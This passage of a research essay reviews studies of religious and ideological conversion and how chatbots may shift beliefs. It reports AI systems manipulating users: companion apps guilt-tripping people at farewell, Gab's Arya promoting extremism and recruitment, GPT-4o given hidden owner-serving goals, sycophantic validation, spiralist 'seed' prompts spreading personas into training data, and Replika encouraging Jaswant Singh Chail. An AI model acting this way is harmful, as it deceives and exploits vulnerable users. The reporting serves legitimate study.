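Her account suggests that strong emotion can change belief indirectly. It can make a person want to stay, and belief may follow if they stay long enough. She could not confirm the later step because she went home, as did most of Barker's guests in London. Her feelings about the group changed much faster than her opinions about its doctrine, so a questionnaire about the doctrine on Sunday evening would have recorded no effect.

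Galanter thought people stayed partly because closeness to the group eased their distress, which he called the relief effect. Some of his early evidence came from followers of the Divine Light Mission, a movement led by a young Indian guru. They recalled fewer psychological symptoms after joining than before, and those who felt closer to other members reported more improvement.

This evidence is open to the same objection as the students' recollections. Cheerful people may also find it easier to feel close to others. The New Zealand survey, which did not depend on memory, does not support the idea that faith itself brings relief. Sibley and Bulbulia found that people with religious faith did not rate their health as having held up any better after the earthquake than people without it. But Galanter's theory is about closeness to a group, and someone can acquire faith without joining one.

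Experiments have isolated some of the physical elements of group emotion. In *Synchrony and Physiological Arousal Increase Cohesion and Cooperation in Large Naturalistic Groups*, Jackson and colleagues (2018) had groups of strangers march around a sports stadium, either in step or out of step, and either fast enough to raise their heart rates or slowly. Marching in step and physical arousal both tended to make the strangers act more like a group afterwards. The researchers assigned people to the different kinds of march, so the result can't be explained by sociable people choosing to march together. But nobody tried to teach the marchers a doctrine, so while the experiment helps explain why the church had its guests sing and play games, it doesn't show whether singing makes people believe.

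### What text and voice can convey

A chatbot can flatter people and stress what it has in common with them, as the church's members did, but it cannot march with them, sing in a circle with them, serve them lunch or surround them with a crowd that is visibly enjoying itself. If group excitement depends on people moving together, text conversations lack one of the oldest ways to produce it.

Text can still produce strong emotion. One of the converts Zinnbauer and Pargament interviewed was a student who read the Bible alone about once a week. When the student reached the Book of Revelation, its descriptions of the end of the world were frightening enough to raise worries about going to hell. The student saw a minister and accepted Christ the next day. The text had caused the fear, and the minister offered a way to end it. A chatbot could do both in one conversation, by describing a catastrophe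 and then explaining what the user must do about it.

Voice conveys tone, laughter and pauses that text leaves out, but it does not necessarily make people more dependent on a chatbot. In the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who spoke to the chatbot were at first less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but these advantages shrank among those who used it heavily. The trial did not test whether voice is more persuasive than text about faith or politics.

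Giving AI a body may weaken a religious message. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jackson and colleagues, which found that exposure to robot preachers undermined people's religious commitment. Listeners may doubt that a machine believes what it preaches. People are less sceptical of AI when they want sympathy. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which outside judges found AI's replies more compassionate than those of human experts. Yin, Jia and Wakslak showed in 2024 that AI could help people feel heard, although labelling the reply as AI-written reduced the benefit. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht reported in 2026 that people chose to receive empathy from a human even though they rated the AI's empathy more highly.

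In these experiments, people could compare AI with a human who was ready to respond. Someone in distress at three in the morning may have only the chatbot to talk to until the next day, so a preference for human sympathy may matter less in a crisis than the experiments imply.

### How companion apps use emotion

The church's members worked hard to persuade guests to stay for the next, longer workshop. Some companion chatbots similarly prolong conversations. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular apps. In about two out of five, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, or hinted at a secret or a photograph the user would miss. Others ignored the goodbye, or described the character seizing the user's arm.

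De Freitas and colleagues then reproduced these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactics increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending messages, by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. The multiple is so large partly because people do very little after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it, especially when the chatbot was needy or controlling.

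This is almost the opposite of the weekend in California, where the anthropologist stayed because she was having fun and left thinking well of her hosts. Guilt and curiosity can keep someone talking for a few more minutes, but a user who leaves annoyed is unlikely to be converted. However, the participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments had only just met the chatbot, so the results don't show how someone with a deep attachment would react. A person who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might respond to its reproaches with remorse rather than irritation, as people do with a partner.

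Emotional tactics look even weaker when the aim is to change someone's mind. In the one-off political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling. Costello and colleagues also reported that an AI arguing against conspiracy theories lost much of its effect when it couldn't use facts and evidence. If the same were true of people in crisis, the best-informed chatbot would be the most dangerous, and its warmth would hardly matter.

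There are good reasons to doubt that this holds for people in crisis. The experiments varied the emotional style of the messages but not the emotional state of the readers. Participants were calm, were paid to discuss a policy, and had no pressing reason to want a new outlook. Such readers have little to respond to in a moving story about housing regulations. A woman whose marriage has just ended may respond differently to a story about someone who rebuilt her life around a cause, because she is trying to decide how to live and facts alone can't settle that.

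Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions minutes after a conversation, so they would have counted a warm exchange as a failure if it left someone's opinions unchanged but brought them back the following night. In their petition experiments, information was the most effective way to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. Someone in crisis who returns to a chatbot every night also hears far more of its arguments than a participant who talks to it once. Warmth may therefore keep a person in the conversation while facts persuade them.

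Crisis could also make people less open to a new worldview. A person who has just lost a job may want practical help with rent and job applications, and may not welcome a chatbot's attempts at intimacy or philosophy. Severe depression can leave people with too little energy to take up a demanding new way of life. The published experiments do not show whether crisis makes people more or less open, because none compared people at a turning point with people whose lives were stable.

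## Public commitment and recruiting others

In some movements, such as Nichiren Shoshu, newcomers start recruiting while they are still learning what to believe. Recruiting adds members, but it may also change the recruiter. If acting for a belief strengthens it, then getting people to act early could help turn verbal converts into total converts.

### Why acting might strengthen a belief

Most people want to seem consistent, to themselves as well as to others. Someone who has argued for a cause once may find it easier to argue for it again than to explain why they have stopped. The psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance also holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict, and that they try to relieve it. For example, a woman who has publicly praised a religion she doubts can relieve the discomfort by letting go of her doubts, since she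 cannot take back the praise.

People can also persuade themselves without feeling discomfort. A convert giving a testimony has to search their memory for signs that the belief is true, and may be convinced by what they find.

Public commitment makes a new belief harder to abandon. Someone who has only thought about the belief can drop it without telling anyone, but someone who has lectured their family about it and left a job for it has to admit the mistake, and may lose their new friends without getting the job back. To avoid this, people can keep acting like believers after they have begun to doubt, so their conduct alone does not prove that they believe.

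### The essay experiment

For decades, psychologists tested dissonance theory mainly by getting students to write arguments for something they opposed, a method called induced compliance. In theory, students who feel free to refuse should change their minds more than students who are told to write, because those who are told to can blame the experimenter. Croyle and Cooper found this in a 1983 experiment, but it had only ten students in each group, and the effect was implausibly large.

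In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. At most of the universities, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to write arguments that they believed a university committee would read. A comparison group suggested other policies for the committee to consider.

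| Average rating | Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | Argued for the policy, told to begin | Wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Change in support for the policy (on a scale of 1 to 9) | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Writing the arguments shifted their opinions by about half a point more than writing about something else did. The students still remained firmly opposed. Those who could refuse moved from an average of 1.6 to 2.6 on the nine-point scale.

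This result is a serious problem for versions of the theory that treat free choice as essential, and for the many earlier studies that relied on it. Festinger's original idea, that inconsistency itself causes discomfort and then a change of mind, has more support, since students who argued against their own view did feel more conflicted. But among students who had been reminded that they could refuse, those who felt most conflicted ended up supporting the policy least, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort drove the change. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this finding because the students rated their discomfort after giving their opinion, and by then a change of mind might already have relieved it.

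Self-persuasion would explain the half-point shift even if participants felt no discomfort, and the experiment could not rule it out. Other dissonance experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, that studies across the field have often been too small to be reliable.

The experiment also lacked most of what makes a public commitment hard to abandon. The students never met the committee, nobody they knew heard them argue for higher fees, and they could go back to opposing the policy the same afternoon without embarrassment. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the writing, so it is unknown whether even the half-point effect lasted.

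### *When Prophecy Fails*

The most famous evidence that commitment protects a belief comes from a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. In 1954 she believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. They warned of a great flood on 21 December and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger and two other psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

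In their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the three psychologists reported that the group had made little effort to recruit before the predicted date of the flood. When no saucers came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted the newspapers they had been avoiding. The psychologists concluded that people who are deeply invested in a belief and have fellow believers around them may try harder to spread it after it is proved wrong.

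Festinger's papers from the study have since become available to researchers. Kelly (2025) uses them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that the book's account is largely false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Martin's messages had told her since April to spread the news. In August her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, wrote to more than 50 editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed his letter, but a magazine did in September. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

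Kelly also found that the psychologists interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, after the first rescue failed to happen, Martin spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of the group's recruiting technique.

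The psychologists helped to produce the events they described. Members believed that Riecken had a special spiritual role and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the expected rescue, he mocked Martin's first explanation for the failure and walked out. Laughead, who had recently lost his job for promoting her teachings, followed him. Riecken confessed to doubts and asked for help. Laughead answered that he had given up nearly everything and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

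Laughead's answer shows clearly how much he stood to lose by backing out, but he gave it because a researcher had asked him to defend his faith. Martin's recovery also seems to have depended on watching someone she trusted overcome his doubts. Similarly, but on a much smaller scale, participants in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment moved towards the persuader's view when the AI called Yuu did.

The group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defense of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings that he examined. He also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions did not increase recruitment and often weakened the movement.

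Kelly has stronger evidence for what happened before the flood date than for what people believed afterwards. Martin's later silence does not show when she stopped believing the prophecy, and Kelly found no record that Laughead ever recanted. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs despite the prophecy's failure. Kelly accepts that they went on believing in messages from space, but says this does not count as belief in the prophecy.

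Martin and the Laugheads gave up a prediction but kept the worldview that had produced it. Their case therefore no longer supports the claim that a failed prediction makes committed believers recruit harder, but it also doesn't show that a failed prediction leads people to abandon their worldview.

### Joining before believing

The sociologist Ziad Munson found better evidence that action can come before belief. For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), he interviewed American anti-abortion activists and people who shared their views but had never been active. Many of the activists had held no strong opinion on abortion when they went to their first event, and some had supported abortion rights. They often went because someone they knew was involved, at a time when their lives were already changing, and their convictions developed as they took part.

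Munson's comparison of activists with inactive sympathisers shows that belief alone often doesn't lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and action in their petition experiments.

Munson's account relies on people's memories, as most studies of conversion do, and it cannot separate the effect of taking action from the effect of the people one meets while doing it. A person who attends a vigil hears speeches, meets committed people and gets invited back. The same problem applies to newcomers who went recruiting with Nichiren Shoshu. A chatbot could suggest going to a meeting, but much of the influence after that would come from the people there.

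### Spiralism

Spiralism is the closest that chatbot users have come to a recruiting movement. It is a loose set of mystical beliefs about AI consciousness that spread online in 2025. The researcher Adele Lopez gave the first detailed description that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). Lopez read hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found and recorded cases by hand in case an AI tampered with the results.

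The cases followed a rough sequence, although the timing varied considerably. In early April 2025, users began to report that ChatGPT had "awakened" or that a being had emerged in their conversations. They usually gave it a name and treated it as a continuing character, or persona. About a month later, they introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto it had written. Many described themselves and the persona as a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic. Their earlier interests disappeared from their accounts. By the summer, some were posting only text the AI had written.

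The personas wrote about "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and endless growth. They called their own awareness "the Flame" and often gave the user the title "Flamebearer". Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* found people calling themselves Flamekeeper, Mirrorwalker and Echo architect. One of them, David, wrote on his Reddit profile that he was there "to remind, to awaken".

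Users spread these ideas by posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. When Lopez tried a few of them on a newer version of ChatGPT, about half worked. Users also saved "spores", files describing a particular persona so that it could continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights or carried messages between two personas. The stated aim of many of the manifestos was to get into the training data for future models.

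Lopez describes such projects as a very consistent development. But TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on an investigation by The Verge, reports that about 30 per cent of the personas that the organisation CivAI tracked went on to organise a project of some kind.

Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, though the number is uncertain. That would be a large following for a new religion if every case were a convert, but it is only about one for every 80,000 weekly ChatGPT users.

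*A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which also summarises The Verge's report, reports that many of the accounts attracted little or no response. Moderators of ordinary Reddit forums quickly removed the posts, but this rarely discouraged the people posting them and often led them to set up their own forums.

### What happened when GPT-4o was withdrawn

Most cases began with GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users grieved as if a friend or partner had died. After they protested, OpenAI restored it within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) had announced two weeks earlier. Posts about spiralism fell sharply after that, according to TechRepublic, but Lopez reported that about half of the accounts originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject.

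The fall fits Lofland and Stark's view that commitment depends on constant contact with fellow believers, if the chatbot is counted as one. But Lopez had noticed interest cooling since August, so the retirement may have sped up an existing decline. The remaining half had lasted for many months, and newer models could sometimes take over the old persona. Barker's research on the Unification Church also showed that losing half of a following in about a year is not unusual for a new religion.

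These figures describe accounts. An owner can stop posting without losing faith, and an account can stay active mainly because an AI supplies the posts.

Lopez found that people had been leaving from the start, most often because the chatbot told them a lie too blatant to excuse. This finding is closer to Kelly's account of failed prophecies than to Festinger's, since people who had posted manifestos for months could still leave when the evidence was plain enough.

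### Whether spiralists are converts

Some users seem to meet all three parts of the definition. They adopted a new worldview, in which AI is conscious and a new era is beginning. They took new titles, and they gave up other interests to spread the message. Lopez distinguishes them from people with AI-associated psychosis and thinks most did not lose touch with reality to that degree. The strongest predictors of involvement included an interest in mysticism, mental illness or neurodivergence, and heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics. The interest in mysticism resembles seekership. But these are Lopez's impressions from public posts, and there was no comparison group.

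It is much less clear that they converted to the same thing. Rolling Stone and The Week (*Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*) both used "cult" in their headlines, but Lopez's post left open whether spiralists shared a coherent ideology or only a set of themes. They have no common leader or membership rules. Some users were upset that others had "stolen" their insights, which suggests that many had arrived at similar ideas separately. Lopez later produced similar behaviour in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism appeared, so a model can write like a spiralist without being trained on spiralist posts.

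Posts that an AI has written are also poor evidence of what the user believes. A commenter on Lopez's post objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but said little about the people. The commenter compared this to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that gets people to copy it, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. If users believed that a conscious being was in danger, posting on its behalf might be misguided kindness. Lopez replied that most users did take spiralism at least somewhat seriously, and that altruism was only part of their motive, because they also enjoyed feeling chosen to be there at the beginning.

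On either account, people posted because they already believed, so spiralism offers little evidence that posting strengthened the belief. Any such effect was probably weak. The students in the essay experiment had to think of their own arguments, whereas spiralists often pasted in arguments that a chatbot had written. Many of them also used Reddit accounts, which don't require a real name, and few people responded, so they could stop with almost no consequences.

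Users who go public about their beliefs have more to lose by changing their minds. A person who runs a community for a persona may disappoint followers, and someone who has told their family about an awakened AI may face years of teasing. A chatbot with a memory could remind a user of what they promised last month, but it cannot tell their friends, so a private chat has no such witnesses until the user tells someone.

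### Beliefs that someone has paid for

People have good reason to be wary of preachers who risk nothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that learners look for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, actions that would be foolish unless the person held the belief. A missionary who gives up a career provides this evidence, as does a believer who goes to prison rather than recant. On this theory, sermons spread a faith much better when the preacher visibly lives by them.

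Jackson and colleagues tested one consequence of this theory in a 2023 study of robot preachers. The Kodaiji temple in Kyoto had introduced an android to interest people in Buddhism, according to KQED. They compared visitors who heard the android preach with visitors who heard a human, then ran a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple and another online. People found the robots less credible than human preachers and showed less religious commitment after hearing a robot. The online experiment suggested that this was partly because people did not think a robot had the kind of mind needed to hold a faith.

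This is good evidence that a machine is a poor substitute for a priest, at least when the audience knows it is a machine and expects a human. It applies less directly to spiralism. A robot in a temple speaks for a religion whose demands it can't share, whereas a user may believe that a persona claiming to be conscious is describing its own experience. Many of the personas also wrote of an "ache" at having no existence beyond the end of a chat. A user who believed this could see OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o as a real loss suffered by the believer who had converted them.

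Other people would have no reason to see it that way. A stranger on Reddit sees a long manifesto, apparently written by an AI and posted by someone who has made no visible sacrifice. This may be part of why so few people read the posts. If so, chatbots may be able to change a user's outlook without giving that user a way to convince others.

No published experiment appears to have had an AI get people to make commitments and then measured whether those commitments changed their later beliefs. The petition experiments measured only whether people signed. The donation experiment offers a hint, since people who gave once at an AI's urging did not become lasting supporters of the charity, though nobody they knew had seen them give.

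## Who or what sets the direction of change

Converts to the D.P. all ended up with the same doctrine because Miss Lee and her followers taught it to them. Spiralists had no common teacher, so the form their ideas took is harder to explain. When conversations with a chatbot change someone's outlook, the direction may come from a designer who wants converts, from leanings the model picked up in training, or from the user, whose existing views an agreeable chatbot can strengthen. These influences can combine, but they put different people at risk. A chatbot built to spread an ideology mainly affects those who choose to use it, while a leaning in a popular assistant could affect almost anyone.

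### A designer who wants converts

Arya is a chatbot from Gab, a fringe social network known for its far-right users. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) compared it with nine mainstream systems in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Two analysts talked to each system about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject they played three kinds of user: one curious about extremist ideas, one who already held them and one who wanted to act on them. Each conversation opened with two standard prompts and ran for up to ten turns.

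The analysts scored about 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). In the table, high-risk replies are those that scored 4 or 5, meaning they clearly reinforced a harmful belief or did worse.

| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General assistant | 1.9 | 14 |
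| Llama (Meta AI) | General assistant | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General assistant | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General assistant | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General assistant | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General assistant | 1.1 | 0 |

Nine in ten of Arya's replies were high risk, compared with about one in 30 from mainstream chatbots. Arya encouraged or escalated extremist views in 97 per cent of its replies to the curious user, but only 60 per cent of those to the user who already held such views. Dukić and colleagues suggest that Arya had less to add to the committed user's views. A chatbot that merely reflected its users' opinions would have been milder with the curious user than with the committed one.

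Gab's chatbot, Arya, often brought up antisemitic and anti-immigrant claims that the analysts had not mentioned, and its replies fitted White Christian nationalism whatever the subject. This is good evidence that Gab set the direction when it configured the chatbot, although the researchers inferred this from Arya's replies and did not examine its instructions.

Arya also directed users towards other believers. The analysts labelled 45 of its high-risk replies as recruitment because they pointed the user to a fringe or extremist group or encouraged them to start one. Users who followed this advice could find human company, which a chatbot cannot provide. A few replies from mainstream chatbots also sent users who complained about women to the online community Men Going Their Own Way or to influencers such as Andrew Tate.

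Dukić and colleagues report that no system, including Arya, encouraged violence. This seems to contradict their own labels, because they classed 26 of Arya's replies as encouraging users to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. They also report in the text that 48 mainstream replies actively encouraged or escalated extremist views, but their tables add up to 25.

Companions averaged 2.0 and mainstream general assistants 1.5. Nomi and Replika account for this gap, since Character.ai scored lower than both Gemini and Llama. The researchers also set up the companions as loyal, edgy and judgement-free friends, so a general assistant playing the same role might also have scored worse.

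Across the mainstream systems, average risk rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it rejected an extremist claim at first but adopted it by the end. Some of the general rise may reflect harder questions, because the analysts wrote their own follow-ups and were told to press a system that seemed to validate harmful ideas. But Claude's average did not rise under the same pressure. It was the only system that consistently de-escalated, and in one conversation it recognised signs of radicalisation and suggested talking to people the user trusted.

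The study tested chatbots' replies, not their effect on readers, so it cannot show that Arya, Gab's chatbot, converts anyone. Many people who open Arya probably already know and share Gab's views. Arya went furthest with the curious user, who may be the least likely to try it. That could change, since Arya reached Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026.

There is little evidence of other chatbots built to win adherents. Hall (2025), who reviews terrorism law for the British government, calls chatbot radicalisation the most difficult problem that generative AI poses for that law in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. According to John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, he reported that people had already made terrorist chatbots, presented as "fun and satirical models", that would promote terrorism if given the right prompts. But Computer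 Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* notes that he considered the threat theoretical without more evidence of use. In September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the US Senate that members of nihilistic online groups were releasing chatbots to do their work faster. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, points out that no public information supports this. There is also no published count of people who have converted through the chatbots that pose as gods or spiritual guides.

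Experiments offer better evidence that a designer can choose which way a chatbot moves people. In the political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the model which side to argue for. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested less obvious influence. In that study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice about matters such as money, health or relationships. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden goal that served its owner, such as getting them to spend more, rely on it emotionally or adopt a preferred worldview. For others, the hidden goal was meant to benefit the user, for example by presenting several perspectives. A third group talked to an ordinary assistant.

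Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations with harmful goals shifted ratings about 10 points in the intended direction, while those with helpful goals shifted them slightly the other way or not at all. Tailoring the conversation to a participant's profile made little difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with many of the helpful messages and so had less room to move. Their result combines five kinds of goal, only one of which involved a worldview, and they measured beliefs immediately after the conversation. The result still shows that a company could influence people without announcing a doctrine.

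### Leanings built into a model

A company may release a model that responds more warmly to some worldviews than others without intending to convert anyone. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested 20 models on 14 religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism. In each test, a simulated user wrote that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, then asked for the model's thoughts. The tests covered all 182 possible moves from one category to another, producing 3,640 replies across the 20 models.

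Another model, GPT 5.4, scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. When six people rated 28 of the replies, the model's scores were usually within a point of their consensus. But it underestimated how encouraging Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Gemini often proposed combining two faiths, which the raters took as encouraging the move but GPT 5.4 scored as support for staying.

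For each religion, *J* is the average score of replies to people thinking of joining it, and *L* is the average score of replies to people thinking of leaving it. *R* is the number of religions, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, and Σ means adding up the results for every religion. Israelsen and colleagues give each model two scores:

- Supportiveness = (1/*R*) Σ (*J* + *L* − 2*m*)
- Asymmetry = (1/*R*) Σ |*J* − *L*|

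Suppose a model's replies average 5.0 for joining a religion and 3.5 for leaving it. The religion adds 5.0 + 3.5 − 8, or 0.5, to the Supportiveness sum, which means the replies are slightly encouraging overall about joining or leaving it. It adds 5.0 − 3.5, or 1.5, to the Asymmetry sum. Swapping the two averages would give the same results, since Asymmetry ignores direction. To see which religions a model's replies favour, the researchers also calculate *J* − *L* with its sign, which here is +1.5.

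These preferences are relative. Every reply counts once towards joining a religion and once towards leaving another, so the signed preferences for all 14 categories must add up to zero. If a model were neutral about everything except becoming a Jehovah's Witness, for which its replies always scored 2, its preference for the Jehovah's Witnesses would be −2. It would then appear to favour each of the other 13 categories by about 0.15, although it had encouraged nobody to join them. Some of the apparent favour towards one religion may therefore be caution about another.

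All 20 models showed some asymmetry. On average, they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism most, and the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. All of them favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses, but they differed on many of the others. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Someone torn between two faiths could therefore get different advice depending on which model they used.

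Because the models differed so much, Israelsen and colleagues suspect that much of the pattern comes from post-training, the later stage in which a company shapes how a model replies. If so, companies may be giving their models religious leanings without meaning to.

None of this proves bias. When a simulated Protestant felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT 5.4 warned of shunning and pressure to conform, and recommended reading accounts by former members. Those are real drawbacks that a good human adviser might mention too. Some religions also demand more of members than others, or do not readily accept converts. A better test would check whether a model gives the same warning about the same practice in every religion that has it. The instructions to GPT 5.4 also described the task as evaluating bias, which may have affected its scores.

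The results also don't show that the models influenced users. The researchers found no model that actively advocated changing religion, and the simulated user always raised the possibility first. Each test was a single question, with no earlier conversation or information about the person. A real person considering a change of religion might ignore an unenthusiastic reply, or reword the question and get a more encouraging one.

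Such leanings are still worth studying because of their potential scale. If a popular assistant slightly encouraged everyone considering a certain faith, it might sway a few who were close to a decision, and neither they nor the company would know. Spiralism may show a stronger leaning, although its followers' earlier interest in mysticism makes it hard to tell how much of their belief came from the model.

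### The user's own starting point

In the faith study, the Claude models discouraged changes of religion on average, while the other companies' models tended to encourage them. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the encouragement. A sycophantic model would support whichever change the user already wanted, whether from Catholicism to Buddhism or the reverse, so the user would set the direction even though the model could help bring the change about.

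*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared strengthening a belief with introducing one. The study used a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American social survey. A second copy of the model identified which belief mattered to each character, then tried either to make that belief more extreme or to promote one the character considered unimportant. In control conversations, it discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

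Over 30 turns, the researchers repeatedly asked how important the belief was to the character and how differently it felt about supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give, whether it would support violent protest, and whether it would go to war. Both approaches raised all six measures above their controls. Reinforcing a belief the character already held raised them more, and also strengthened related beliefs that the two copies had not discussed.

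This fits the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues modelled, in which a user's suspicions and an agreeable chatbot's replies reinforce each other. But the comparison between old and new beliefs was uneven, because the unimportant beliefs came from a list of trivial opinions, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The experiment shows that a belief the character cared about was easier to intensify than a trivial one, but not how either compares with a rival religion or ideology.

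AI characters are also weak evidence about people. Seckin and colleagues write that AI agents "are not models of humans". A character loses nothing by offering money or volunteering for war, has no friends who might object, and cannot reconsider overnight. Some characters replied that they were neutral AI systems with no money or time to give. The important beliefs included the view that being outdoors improves well-being, and it is unclear what a model's willingness to fight a war over that belief would mean. The answers also changed when the researchers reworded the question about war.

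The central result held without the replies in which the model broke character, and in a repeat of the main comparison on two other models. It is therefore probably a real property of such models, which matters if people let AI agents act on their behalf. Seckin and colleagues also cite some evidence about people, a 2025 study in which Rathje and colleagues reported that sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme and increased overconfidence.

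The mainstream companions in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests often gave this kind of agreement. Uncritical validation was the most common type of reply from Nomi (49 per cent) and Replika (43 per cent), but it made up only 3 to 7 per cent of replies from Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok. The two companions would often have agreed with an extremist, and they might have done the same for anyone else with a grievance.

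Strengthening a person's existing belief usually radicalises them without converting them. The exception is someone who is already divided. If a religious believer tells an agreeable chatbot about their doubts every night but seldom mentions what they still value in their faith, the chatbot may strengthen only the doubts. The believer could then adopt a new worldview that the chatbot never proposed.

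### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had been confiding in Sarai, an AI companion he had created on Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives enough dates in its account of the evidence to separate what Chail brought to the conversations from what the chatbot added.

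Chail said his main motive was revenge for the massacre at Amritsar in 1919, when troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed Indians. He told a psychiatrist that he had thought of doing something to the royal family since primary school. Around April 2021, after the Army turned him down, he came to believe he was a Sith Lord, a kind of Star Wars villain. In September he searched online for information about the royal family's Christmas at Sandringham, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

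He joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days after buying the weapon and 23 days before his arrest. He gave different accounts of when the plan began, ranging from childhood to a few months beforehand, and he wrote that he would edit the lies out of his journal. But the search and the purchase, whose dates do not depend on his memory, both came before he began talking to Sarai.

The chatbot's replies were inconsistent. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it did not think so. On 22 December it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

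Christian Brown, the psychiatrist who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought Chail's loneliness, depression and wish to die had made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement from the chatbot, Sarai. Chail told Brown that being with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motivation. Chail had heard a female voice since childhood and came to believe that the voice and the chatbot were the same person, so Sarai became part of an experience he already had.

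Chail also partly credited a chatbot with stopping him. He told police he had surrendered because he remembered a woman telling him earlier that month that his purpose was to live, which matches the message of 11 December. He had reason to claim he had changed his mind, and he first told the officer that he had come to kill the Queen. But he did surrender as soon as the officer challenged him.

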